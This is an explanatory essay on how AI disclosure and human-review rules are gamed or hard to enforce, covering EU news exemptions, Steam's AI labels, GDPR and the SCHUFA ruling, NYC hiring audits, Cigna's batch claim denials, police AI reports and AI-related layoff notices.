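The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. Spelling checks, quick approvals, automated reviews and editorial policies that nobody applies aren't enough. The publisher must also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible. If AI substantially rewrites the text after the editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies.

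To qualify, an article seems to need only one knowledgeable person to read it, check its facts and approve it, perhaps without changing a word. The Commission doesn't specify how long the review must take or how many facts the reviewer must check. An editor who verifies three of an article's twelve claims could sincerely call that fact-checking.

Editors may not have time to check every AI draft properly. An editor with 40 drafts to clear in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, she can review only 16, and the other 24 should be labelled. If she approves all 40 anyway, they will all appear without labels, with a publisher named as responsible for them.

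According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, national market surveillance authorities enforce the rule, along with the EU's AI Office for systems it supervises and the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions. An authority could ask the publisher for drafts, messages and staff rotas. Readers can only look for mistakes, and even a careful reviewer misses some. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually settle how much review the law requires.

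The exemption is still defensible. Readers of a news article mainly need it to be accurate and need someone to be accountable for it, and a publisher that wants to avoid the label has a reason to pay for checking. If a proper review costs less than the label would, the publisher will choose the review, much as Chilean yogurt makers chose to cut the sugar. But a fake review costs almost nothing, so the incentive works only if the publisher thinks someone might ask for proof.

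### What happened when Steam changed the question?

Steam, the main online shop for PC games, introduced AI disclosures in January 2024. Its owner, Valve, asked developers to describe any content made with the help of AI tools during development, including "art/code/sound", according to VGC's *Steam pages will now disclose which games use AI-generated content*. Developers also had to disclose anything AI would generate while people were playing.

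In January 2026 Valve narrowed the first category. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form to specify that it's focused on AI-generated content* reports that the form now covers AI content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". PCGamesN adds that store pages and marketing materials still count. Coding assistants, office work and concept art that never reaches players now seem to fall outside the rule. The change wasn't entirely clear to developers, because in March 2026 Valve's *Content Survey*, the form's help page, still included a question about AI-made code.

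Such a change can make disclosure trends misleading. Suppose 30 of every 100 games contain AI art and another 20 used AI only for coding. Honest developers would disclose 50 under the old rule. A year later, 40 contain AI art and another 40 used AI only for coding. The share made with AI has risen from 50% to 80%, but honest disclosures have fallen to 40% because the new rule exempts coding.

In fact, disclosures rose steeply despite the narrower rule. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it, but Steam's slop problem is obvious* gives these counts from the tracking site SteamDB:

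| Year of release | Games released | With an AI disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% |

Games with an AI disclosure account for 7,634 of the 8,384 extra releases in 2026. The increase seems to come more from new AI-made games than from existing developers becoming more honest. Greater honesty would have reduced the number of games without a disclosure, but that number rose slightly. A Reddit user's separate count put the share of new releases with a disclosure at 49.9% in October, as 松本 reports in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (2026). Among 2026 releases, 47% of games with fewer than 10 reviews had a disclosure, compared with 14% of those with at least 1,000. Popular games may use less AI, or their makers may have more to lose by admitting it.

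The disclosures on Steam give only a rough idea of how much the new rule leaves out. Among 18,364 released games with a disclosure, 2,556 mentioned code, 951 brainstorming or prototyping, and 130 testing, according to We Love It's *AI Disclosures*. Even if these groups don't overlap, at most a fifth of the disclosures would be unnecessary under the new rule, and the true share is probably much smaller because many of these games also used AI for art. But the count probably misses many games that used AI only for coding, because most games with a disclosure came out in 2026, when developers no longer had to mention that use.

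Comparisons between years should include only uses that both versions cover, such as art, music and voices. Even then, past figures can change because developers can add a disclosure after release, as GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* points out.

### Who moved the line?

Valve's redefinition and a seller's reclassification both leave players with fewer disclosures, but researchers can allow for Valve's change because it applied to everyone from a known date. A developer who calls finished AI art "reference material" changes the description of only one game, and nobody else knows unless the AI use is visible in the art.

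Some players think they have caught developers understating their use of AI. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) quotes a Steam review of a game whose developer said AI had only generated pictures as "creative references and sources of inspiration". The reviewer had noticed some hands with three fingers and others with more than five. Another developer admitted using AI for audio, but a player thought AI had made more than that. Other players used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to check a developer's claim to have always been open about AI.

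These cases can't show how common the practice is, because the researchers read 600 reviews that mentioned AI and deliberately chose more negative than positive ones. Players can also mistake human work for AI, since people draw bad hands too. But the "creative references" excuse is more useful to developers under the new rule, because they no longer have to disclose AI pictures that really served only as references.

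A rule-maker can have selfish reasons too. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* attributes Valve's change to a backlash from developers, who complained that the label attracted bad reviews however little AI they had used. Valve takes a share of sales, so it also loses money when a label puts buyers off. PC Gamer favours a more innocent explanation, which is that the old question had become hard to answer because almost every program developers use now includes some generative AI.

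The new question is also easier to check. Valve compares developers' answers with the game and its store page before release. Its staff can check a picture for signs of AI, but finished software rarely shows whether a person or a coding assistant wrote it. The narrower rule may therefore be more useful than a broad one Valve can't enforce.

Players may not realise how narrow it is, though. In a mid-2026 survey of about 3,800 committed Steam users, 56% wanted developers to disclose AI coding tools, according to Game Industry Library. This Is Game SEA's *9 in 10 Developers Believe Steam Must Clearly Disclose AI Usage* reports that nearly half of 826 games professionals in another survey disagreed with limiting disclosure to what players encounter. People who expect broader disclosure may read more into a missing notice than it means.

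### Why would anyone label everything?

Food makers in the United States have had to declare sesame as an allergen since 1 January 2023. The seeds spread easily around a bakery, and cleaning the equipment well enough to keep them out of other products is expensive. Some companies instead added a little sesame flour to bread that had never contained any and listed it as an ingredient. The Food and Drug Administration said it didn't support this, but the law allowed it. People with sesame allergies lost foods they used to eat safely.

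In June 2024, the FDA warned Bimbo Bakeries, which makes Sara Lee bread, about labels listing sesame or nuts that weren't in the recipes. Other companies had made such labels true by adding sesame to their food. An advertiser could similarly make an AI label true by running every photograph through an AI filter, but it has little reason to, since few AI labelling rules penalize unnecessary labels.

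California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, has a similar imbalance. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to chemicals the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business that fails to warn can be fined up to $2,500 a day, and private citizens can sue and keep part of the penalty. Needless warnings usually cost nothing, so warnings hang in car parks and hotels across the state. In 2016, the researchers Lisa Robinson, Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued that people can't tell serious risks from trivial ones when both carry much the same warning.

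Yet Proposition 65 seems to have changed products. Researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed people at 32 manufacturers and retailers, and most said the law had led them to reformulate. The interviews can't measure how much safer the products became. Still, a warning can influence manufacturers even when shoppers ignore it, though it loses that influence if every competitor's product carries the same one.

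The remake of the game *Tomb Raider* may be an example involving AI. Its Steam page carried an AI notice, although the studio, Crystal Dynamics, described the finished content as human-crafted. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* argues that if this description was accurate, Steam's rules didn't require the notice. The studio may have been cautious, or AI may have contributed to something players would see, making "human-crafted" a generous description.

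Vague notices are more like a blanket "may contain AI" label. In We Love It's data, 1,150 games, or 6.3% of those with a disclosure, had notices without specifics about how AI was used. A developer can paste such a notice onto every store page without checking anything, like the identical paragraphs in 95 conference papers. Many of these notices may be true, but a player can't learn from them whether AI wrote the story or drew one icon.

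Whether over-labelling saves money depends mostly on the cost of the label and the cost of finding out whether it is required. Suppose an agency has 100 adverts from freelancers, 10 of which contain AI material that the law requires it to label, but it doesn't know which ones. Each missing label will cost it $2,500 on average in fines.

| Agency's policy | Total cost if a label loses $100 in sales | Total cost if a label loses $500 in sales |
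|---|---|---|
| Label nothing | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Label everything | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Check every advert for $300, then label accurately | $31,000 | $35,000 |
| Check every advert for $50, then label accurately | $6,000 | $10,000 |

When checking costs $300, the agency labels everything if people barely mind AI, and nothing if they mind it a lot. It never labels accurately. A larger fine would stop it from leaving everything unlabelled, but could push it towards labelling everything instead. Cheaper checking makes accurate labelling the agency's best option in both cases.

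When there are too many labels, people also stop reading them, including the accurate ones. In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, Irfan (2026) compares AI labels with cookie banners, which many people now accept without reading. Steam's AI notices already get little attention. In a survey reported in WN Hub's *Only 8% of gamers are strictly against AI-generated content in Steam games*, 10.9% of users said they never read them and 44.7% said they only glanced at them. Over-labelling may not be the cause, since most Steam games still have no notice and the notices appear low on the page.

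### Would finer categories help?

A single "AI-generated" label leads many people to assume that AI made the whole work, as Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) explain in *Understanding AI transparency*, a summary of research for the EU's AI Office. They suggest telling readers whether AI generated or edited the work, what information it drew on and which editorial standards applied. This fits how people work, since few writers who used AI for an outline and two awkward paragraphs would describe the result as simply "human" or "AI".

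The objection is that every new boundary gives people another place to reclassify their work. The five writers from the unravelling example illustrate both sides. Their articles were worth 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 to readers, depending on how much AI each writer had used.

Suppose there are only two labels, and the first three writers count as "AI-assisted". Readers pay the average for each group, which is 90 for assisted articles and 65 for generated ones. The writer who used AI for three quarters of an article can then gain 25 by calling it assisted. With five labels, that writer earns 70 by being honest and 80 by claiming to have used AI for only half, a gain of just 10.

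However, finer categories also give more people a reason to understate their AI use. With two labels, the writer who used AI for half an article earned 90 and gained nothing by claiming a quarter. With five, that claim gains 10. Each small lie is still less profitable than it was with two labels. This benefit disappears when a client or journal bans everything above a certain level, because the whole reward for lying then comes from getting under that limit, as it did for Chilean cereals just above the sugar limit.

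Sometimes it is better to remove the boundary between two categories, as Medicare did by paying insurers the same for diabetes with and without complications. A platform could likewise use one label for both edited and generated pictures, but Meta's experience with retouched photographs suggests many honest users would object.

Categories based on the amount of AI used also don't measure how misleading the content is. *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels, But Ensuring Media Accuracy Is No Easy Task* (Leibowicz, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a genuine video of a president in which AI has generated a single word, a profanity. The video would count as lightly edited, but it could mislead more people than a cartoon generated entirely by AI.

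Steam players have had more success with categories that name what AI made, such as the voices, music or cover art. If a developer discloses "some audio", a player who sees suspicious pictures has a specific claim to challenge. If the disclosure were "20% AI", the player couldn't tell whether the pictures contradicted it.

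## Does "a human made this decision" stay true?

An organisation can go further than calling a decision "AI-assisted" and say that a person made it. Many legal duties apply only when software decides alone or has the most influence on the outcome, so adding a person to the process can remove them. The organisation saves the most money if that person does very little. Token human review is a sign-off too brief or too constrained to change the automated result.

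### How does adding a human remove a duty?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as when a lender refuses a loan or an employer rejects a job applicant. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then explain the logic involved, let the person contest the outcome and have a human review it on request.

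A bank whose loan officer approves every refusal can argue that the rules on "solely" automated decisions don't apply. In their 2018 guidance, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But a customer can't tell from a signed refusal letter how closely the loan officer reviewed the decision.

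New York City's rules for hiring software leave more room. Employers must commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates that they use the software. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies these duties to tools used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), a tool meets that description only if the employer does one of three things:

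- relies on its score or ranking alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

The law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the interview and work history 30% each. Cutting the software's weight to 30% and raising the other two to 35% each removes the duties, even if the same people get the jobs. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), closes one loophole by counting early screening as a decision, so an employer can't let software reject most applicants and then point to its interviews with the rest. But applicants can't see the weights at any stage.

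### What did the SCHUFA ruling change?

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but wouldn't reveal how it weighted the information, which it called a trade secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

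The EU's Court of Justice rejected the defence that a human made the decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are made solely by automated means and have a significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score. Software produced the score without human help, and the German court had found that a bank receiving a low score refused the loan in almost all cases. The score was therefore already an automated decision, and a loan officer's later approval of the refusal did not change that.

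The court was worried about circumvention. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, OQ would have had a right to an explanation but no way to get one. SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain its scoring because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how the scoring worked.

The ruling narrows this loophole but doesn't close it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. A bank that lends to 30 of every 100 low-scoring applicants could argue that it doesn't draw "strongly" on the score, and the court gave no percentage at which that argument would succeed. Some banks may respond by examining low-scoring applicants properly, which would be an improvement, but others could approve a few just to appear less reliant on the score.

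The court's reasoning also relied on three parties being involved. A bank that builds its own scoring model can explain it, so the worry about a missing explanation is weaker. Such a case would depend on whether the bank's staff had really reviewed the refusal.

### Why can't anyone count New York's missing notices?

For Wright, Muenster and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

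These numbers are very low, but they don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use hiring software. Others may have sent notices to applicants by email, which the students wouldn't have seen because they didn't apply. An employer can also decide that its software falls outside the definition, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell an employer that is exempt from one that is breaking the rules.

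We therefore can't calculate how many employers had audits as a share of those using software that the law covers. The share was 100% if only the 14 employers with audits used such software, about 10% if half of the 267 did, and 5% if all of them did.

The published audits also look suspiciously good. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employers treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began searching.

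An employer has good reason to keep a bad audit private. The city doesn't require employers to act on a poor result, but a rejected applicant could use the published figures in court. A discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

The city has done little to make violations more likely to be discovered. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relies mostly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department also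 asks complainants to name the software, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but when the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. Both reviews covered only companies known to have published an audit, so they provide no information about employers that published none. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted most of the recommendations but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to look for violations that nobody had reported.

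### What can a doctor review in 1.2 seconds?

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna listed the diagnoses it considered acceptable for each test or treatment. Software compared every claim with the list and flagged the mismatches. Former employees said company doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

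Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Patients received a letter, signed by a doctor, saying their test or treatment wasn't medically necessary.

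The savings depended on the review being quick. Former executives said that the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per denied claim, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A full review of each denial would probably have cost more than that, so Cigna would often have been better off paying the claim than reviewing it properly.

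Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to about 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look again at the other 285,000 decisions.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing.

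Part of this dispute is about what "review" means. If a claim's codes don't match the policy, a doctor can confirm the mismatch very quickly, and Cigna may be entitled to refuse payment. But the letters stated a medical judgement about a particular patient, and the codes may leave out why that patient needed the test. ProPublica's main example was Nick van Terheyden, whose blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test.

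By August 2026, no court had decided whether Cigna's reviews were adequate. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed three of the six named plaintiffs and the patients' main claim, that their insurance plans entitled them to the payments. The judge let the remaining plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests, and let some of them bring a claim under California's unfair competition law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remain, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the trial is due to start on 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

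In a separate suit, plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care. The case has survived a major challenge, and the company has had to turn over internal information, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

### What do the new insurance laws require?

Many states already required a doctor to review medical denials when Cigna was signing them in batches. States have since passed more specific laws. Four did so in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). By August of that year, six states required a clinician's final review before an insurer could reject a claim, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more laws on insurers' use of AI.

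One reason for these laws, according to the preamble to the Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), is that patients can't always tell "who the decision maker is". The laws differ in how much they require of the clinician and what evidence the insurer has to keep or publish. The table draws on the Colorado General Assembly's text and on summaries by Becker's, the American Medical Association, the National Law Review and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*.

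| State | What must happen before a medical denial | What the insurer must keep or report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona (passed 2025) | The medical director reviews it individually and doesn't rely solely on any other source | – | American Medical Association |
| Alabama (October 2026) | The decision reflects the patient's own circumstances and isn't made by AI alone | Disclosure that it used AI | Becker's |
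| Washington (June 2026) | A licensed professional evaluates the specific clinical issues | Annual reports on AI-aided denials | National Law Review; RISE Health |
| Colorado (passed 2026) | A competent clinician reviews and approves it | Enough audit information to show compliance | Colorado General Assembly |
| Utah (January 2027) | A reviewer uses independent medical judgement | Public approval and denial statistics | RISE Health |

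A ban on decisions made "solely" by AI has the same weakness as Article 22. Cigna's doctors approved the denials, so an insurer with a similar system could say it already complies. Arizona requires an individual review, which is harder to reconcile with signing 50 denials at a time.

Another advantage of Arizona's law is that it doesn't depend on a definition of AI. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". A list of matching codes is much simpler than a language model, so an insurer could argue that a law about AI doesn't apply to it. That argument wouldn't work in Arizona, where the doctor may not rely solely on a recommendation from any source.

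But a rule about how a doctor should think is hard to enforce without records. Colorado's requirement to keep audit information may therefore be more useful than stronger wording about judgement, if the information includes how long each review took and regulators ask to see it.

### What if nobody kept the draft?

Axon, which makes body cameras for police, sells a program called Draft One that writes a first draft of a police report from the camera's audio. The officer edits the draft and signs it. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the program didn't save the original draft, so after the officer had finished, nobody could find out which sentences the software had written or whether the officer had changed any of them.

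This matters most when a report is wrong. If an officer's testimony contradicts the report, the officer can blame the software, and a defence lawyer has no draft to check that claim against. By signing, the officer vouches for every word, but the signature would look the same if the officer hadn't read the report.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 524, has required police reports written wholly or partly with AI to say so. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and record who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on.

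Keeping the AI's draft makes it possible to test the signature. University of California researchers needed both the drafts and the final notes to find that doctors were adding words of doubt to AI-drafted notes. If an officer signed 200 reports without changing a word of any draft, a supervisor would have reason to compare some of them with the footage. Unchanged drafts aren't proof of carelessness, since some will be accurate, but 200 in a row would be surprising.

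### Does human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. It argues that people are bad at overseeing software because they tend to defer to it when it is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right. The policies make flawed software acceptable anyway, Green argues, because officials can answer any criticism by saying that a person has the final say. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of whoever chose the software.

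Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

Cigna's system fits the second argument well, if ProPublica's account is right. Cigna used the list to decide which claims to deny, but the doctors' signatures made the denials look like medical decisions and probably helped them satisfy the law.

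Some human review does work. Van Terheyden eventually took his case to a reviewer outside Cigna, who read his medical record, concluded that the test had been necessary and got the decision reversed. The doctors who signed the original denials in batches had no time to read anything, so their failure to catch mistakes isn't good evidence that people can't catch them.

One successful appeal doesn't refute Green, though. It took seven months and an unusually persistent patient who was himself a doctor. Green's evidence also includes people who have time to look and still defer to the software. His proposal seems right even if he is too pessimistic about reviewers, because an agency whose reviewers catch errors should be able to demonstrate it.

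### How can anyone tell real review from token review?

The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest sign of human review to measure, since most software can log it. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so an average that low rules out proper review. A long time is much weaker evidence, because a reviewer who knows about the log can leave a file open and do something else.

The overruling rate, which is how often reviewers reject the software's answer, is more informative but easy to misread. If the software is wrong in a share *w* of cases, and the reviewer overrules a share *s* of the wrong answers and a share *e* of the right ones, the overruling rate is

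*ws* + (1 − *w*)*e*.

The table illustrates the difficulty with four invented reviewers. Its last column covers a hypothetical test in which a supervisor secretly adds 100 cases where the software's answer is known to be wrong.

| Reviewer | Software's error rate | Overruling rate | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with good software | 1% | 0.9% | 90 |
| Approves everything | 10% | 0% | 0 |
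| Careful, with poor software | 10% | 9% | 90 |
| Overrules 9% at random to meet a quota | 10% | 9% | 9 |

The first two reviewers overrule at almost the same rate, as do the last two, but only one in each pair is doing the job. A regulator who demanded a minimum overruling rate would get more reviewers like the fourth, much as Campbell's law predicts. Planted errors show which reviewers are doing the job, for the same reason that retests exposed cheating in Chicago's schools. However, reviewers who learned to recognise the planted cases could defeat the test.

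Appeals are a poor substitute for this kind of test. The 90% error rate often attributed to UnitedHealth's algorithm comes from a lawsuit, where it refers only to denials that patients appealed. Those patients probably had stronger cases than those who didn't appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower.

A reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the software, as the EU requires of editors who approve AI-written news. Most reviewers formally have it, but overruling may take ten minutes of paperwork while agreeing takes one click, and a reviewer who has to clear 60 cases an hour will soon stop disagreeing. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A regulator could ask companies for their caseload targets and for how often managers reversed reviewers who had overruled the software.

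Reviewers may also fear being blamed if they overrule the software and are wrong. In 2026, California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill on protection for clinicians who override decision software and on their responsibility when they don't. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

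## When do firms claim more AI, or more human work, than there is?

Companies have reason to play down AI when they reject a patient's claim or a job application, and to exaggerate it to investors, who may reward them for automating. Layoffs are a useful test because the same employer often has to explain the same job cuts to the government, its staff and its shareholders.

### Why has no employer ticked New York's box?

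Under New York's WARN Act, large employers must give notice of mass layoffs, usually 90 days ahead. In March 2025 the state's Department of Labor began asking on the notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. An employer that answers yes must name the technology.

Over nearly a year, 162 employers in New York filed more than 750 WARN notices covering almost 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as a reason, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*. The count was still zero in May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is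 taking your job* (2026) repeated the zero count in December, but gave no new total and referred only to "the year since" the change, so it may not include filings from the summer and autumn.

An employer can leave the AI checkbox on New York's WARN form blank without lying, because it may not be clear whether or when the box must be ticked. The state added the question to the form but not to the law, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the checkbox as mandatory, but according to the National Law Review this is unclear. Employers may also be unsure whether a chatbot counts as "automation", or whether to tick the box if AI was only one of several causes. Before the form changed, the state's labour commissioner had admitted that defining an AI-related layoff would be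 a challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*.

Employers also gain nothing by ticking the box. An article quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) warns of "real reputational risk" in blaming a layoff on AI. Leaving the box blank attracts no attention, and nobody outside the company can easily show that the blank is wrong.

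### Why do the national figures look so different?

Employers blame AI much more readily in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. By the end of November 2026, employers had attributed 142,393 of that year's cuts to AI, according to Giella. That was 21% of the 692,510 cuts that Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report*.

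This 21% is not directly comparable with New York's zero, because most of the New York notices date from 2025, when employers blamed AI much less often. In the first 11 months of that year, they cited it for 54,694 of 1,170,821 cuts, or 4.7%.

If each of the 162 employers had an independent 5% chance of making AI-related cuts, the chance that none of them did would be about 1 in 4,000. But a few large companies may account for most AI-related cuts, so the share of employers making them could be smaller. If it were only 1%, the chance of seeing none among 162 would be about 1 in 5.

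The two counts also measure different things. Challenger counts plans, some of which stretch over years. Procter & Gamble, a household-goods maker, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. If it does so partly by not replacing people who leave, many of those jobs will never appear in a layoff notice.

New York's rules also leave out many layoffs. An employer generally has to file if it lays off at least 250 full-time workers within 30 days, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the site's workers. A bank with 3,000 people in one building could lay off 200 of them without telling the state.

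The wording of the question can change the result too. Suppose a company dismisses 100 people, 60 because of falling sales and 40 because a new chatbot lets it manage without them. The best count of jobs cut because of AI is then 40. But if the company's press release gives AI as the main reason, a national count could attribute all 100 cuts to AI. If the company reads New York's question as asking for the main cause and decides that was falling sales, the state will record none.

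### Are employers hiding AI or exaggerating it?

Some employers are probably under-reporting to the state. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey published in September 2025, about 1% of service firms in the region said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. The survey didn't name the firms, so they had little to gain from their answers. Most of them presumably hadn't made large layoffs, so among those that had, the share that laid off workers because of AI should be higher than 1%. That makes zero out of 162 harder to explain by chance, though some of the layoffs in the survey may have been too small to require a notice.

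Some firms also appear to exaggerate AI's role to investors. When the payments company Block said in February 2026 that AI tools would let it manage with little more than half its staff, its share price jumped. Investors might have welcomed the lower wage bill whatever the reason, but AI was also the more flattering explanation for the cuts. Challenger records the reasons employers give for job cuts but cannot check them against internal records.

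Outsiders can easily misjudge AI's role in layoffs. 710 WOR's *Amazon Lays Off 660 NYC Workers Amid AI Shift* (2025) reports the company's New York cuts alongside remarks by its chief executive, Andy Jassy, that AI would reduce the need for some roles. But a few weeks earlier Jassy had told investors that the company's latest layoffs were "not even really AI-driven, not right now", and blamed excess layers of management. If that was true, Amazon was right to leave the box blank, and the headline overstated AI's role.

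The national monthly totals of job cuts blamed on AI also change too suddenly to be a good guide to how fast AI is displacing workers. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, more than 16 times the October figure, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown that much in a month, but a few large announcements can produce such a jump even if every one of them is honest.

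The evidence points to errors in both directions, but it can't establish how large either one is. A better test would compare what each employer told the state and what it told investors about the same layoff. A company that credited AI on an earnings call but left the box blank on the state form would need to explain the discrepancy. It would also help if companies had to say what the AI now does. Challenger and the labour data company Lightcast want employers who cite AI to name the work it changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

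### Will the newer laws get better answers?

Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's governor signed a similar bill, SB 951, in September. Starting in July 2027, it will require employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, and the state will publish a summary every quarter.

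Writing the question into law gives companies one less excuse not to answer it, but California kept its existing penalties and its thresholds for filing a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. California's test also seems narrower than New York's, because AI can contribute to a layoff without causing it. The company that dismissed 100 people could argue that falling sales caused the layoffs.

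New York's legislature has passed a more ambitious bill, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affected their workforce. They would have to estimate how many workers AI had displaced (Thompson Coburn, *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*). They would also report jobs they had created because of AI and jobs they had chosen not to refill (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

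A company asked for an estimate can give a number, such as 40, which a checkbox doesn't allow. Counting unfilled jobs also matters, because a company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave never files a layoff notice.

Senator George Borrello, who voted against the bill, objected to its $500-a-day fine and asked how anyone would know that AI had affected a job, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). He gave the example of a business that uses ChatGPT to produce an advert instead of hiring someone. This is a real difficulty because nobody can observe whom the business would otherwise have hired. The fine he described is also for failing to file, so a company could avoid it by filing a report with zero for every figure.

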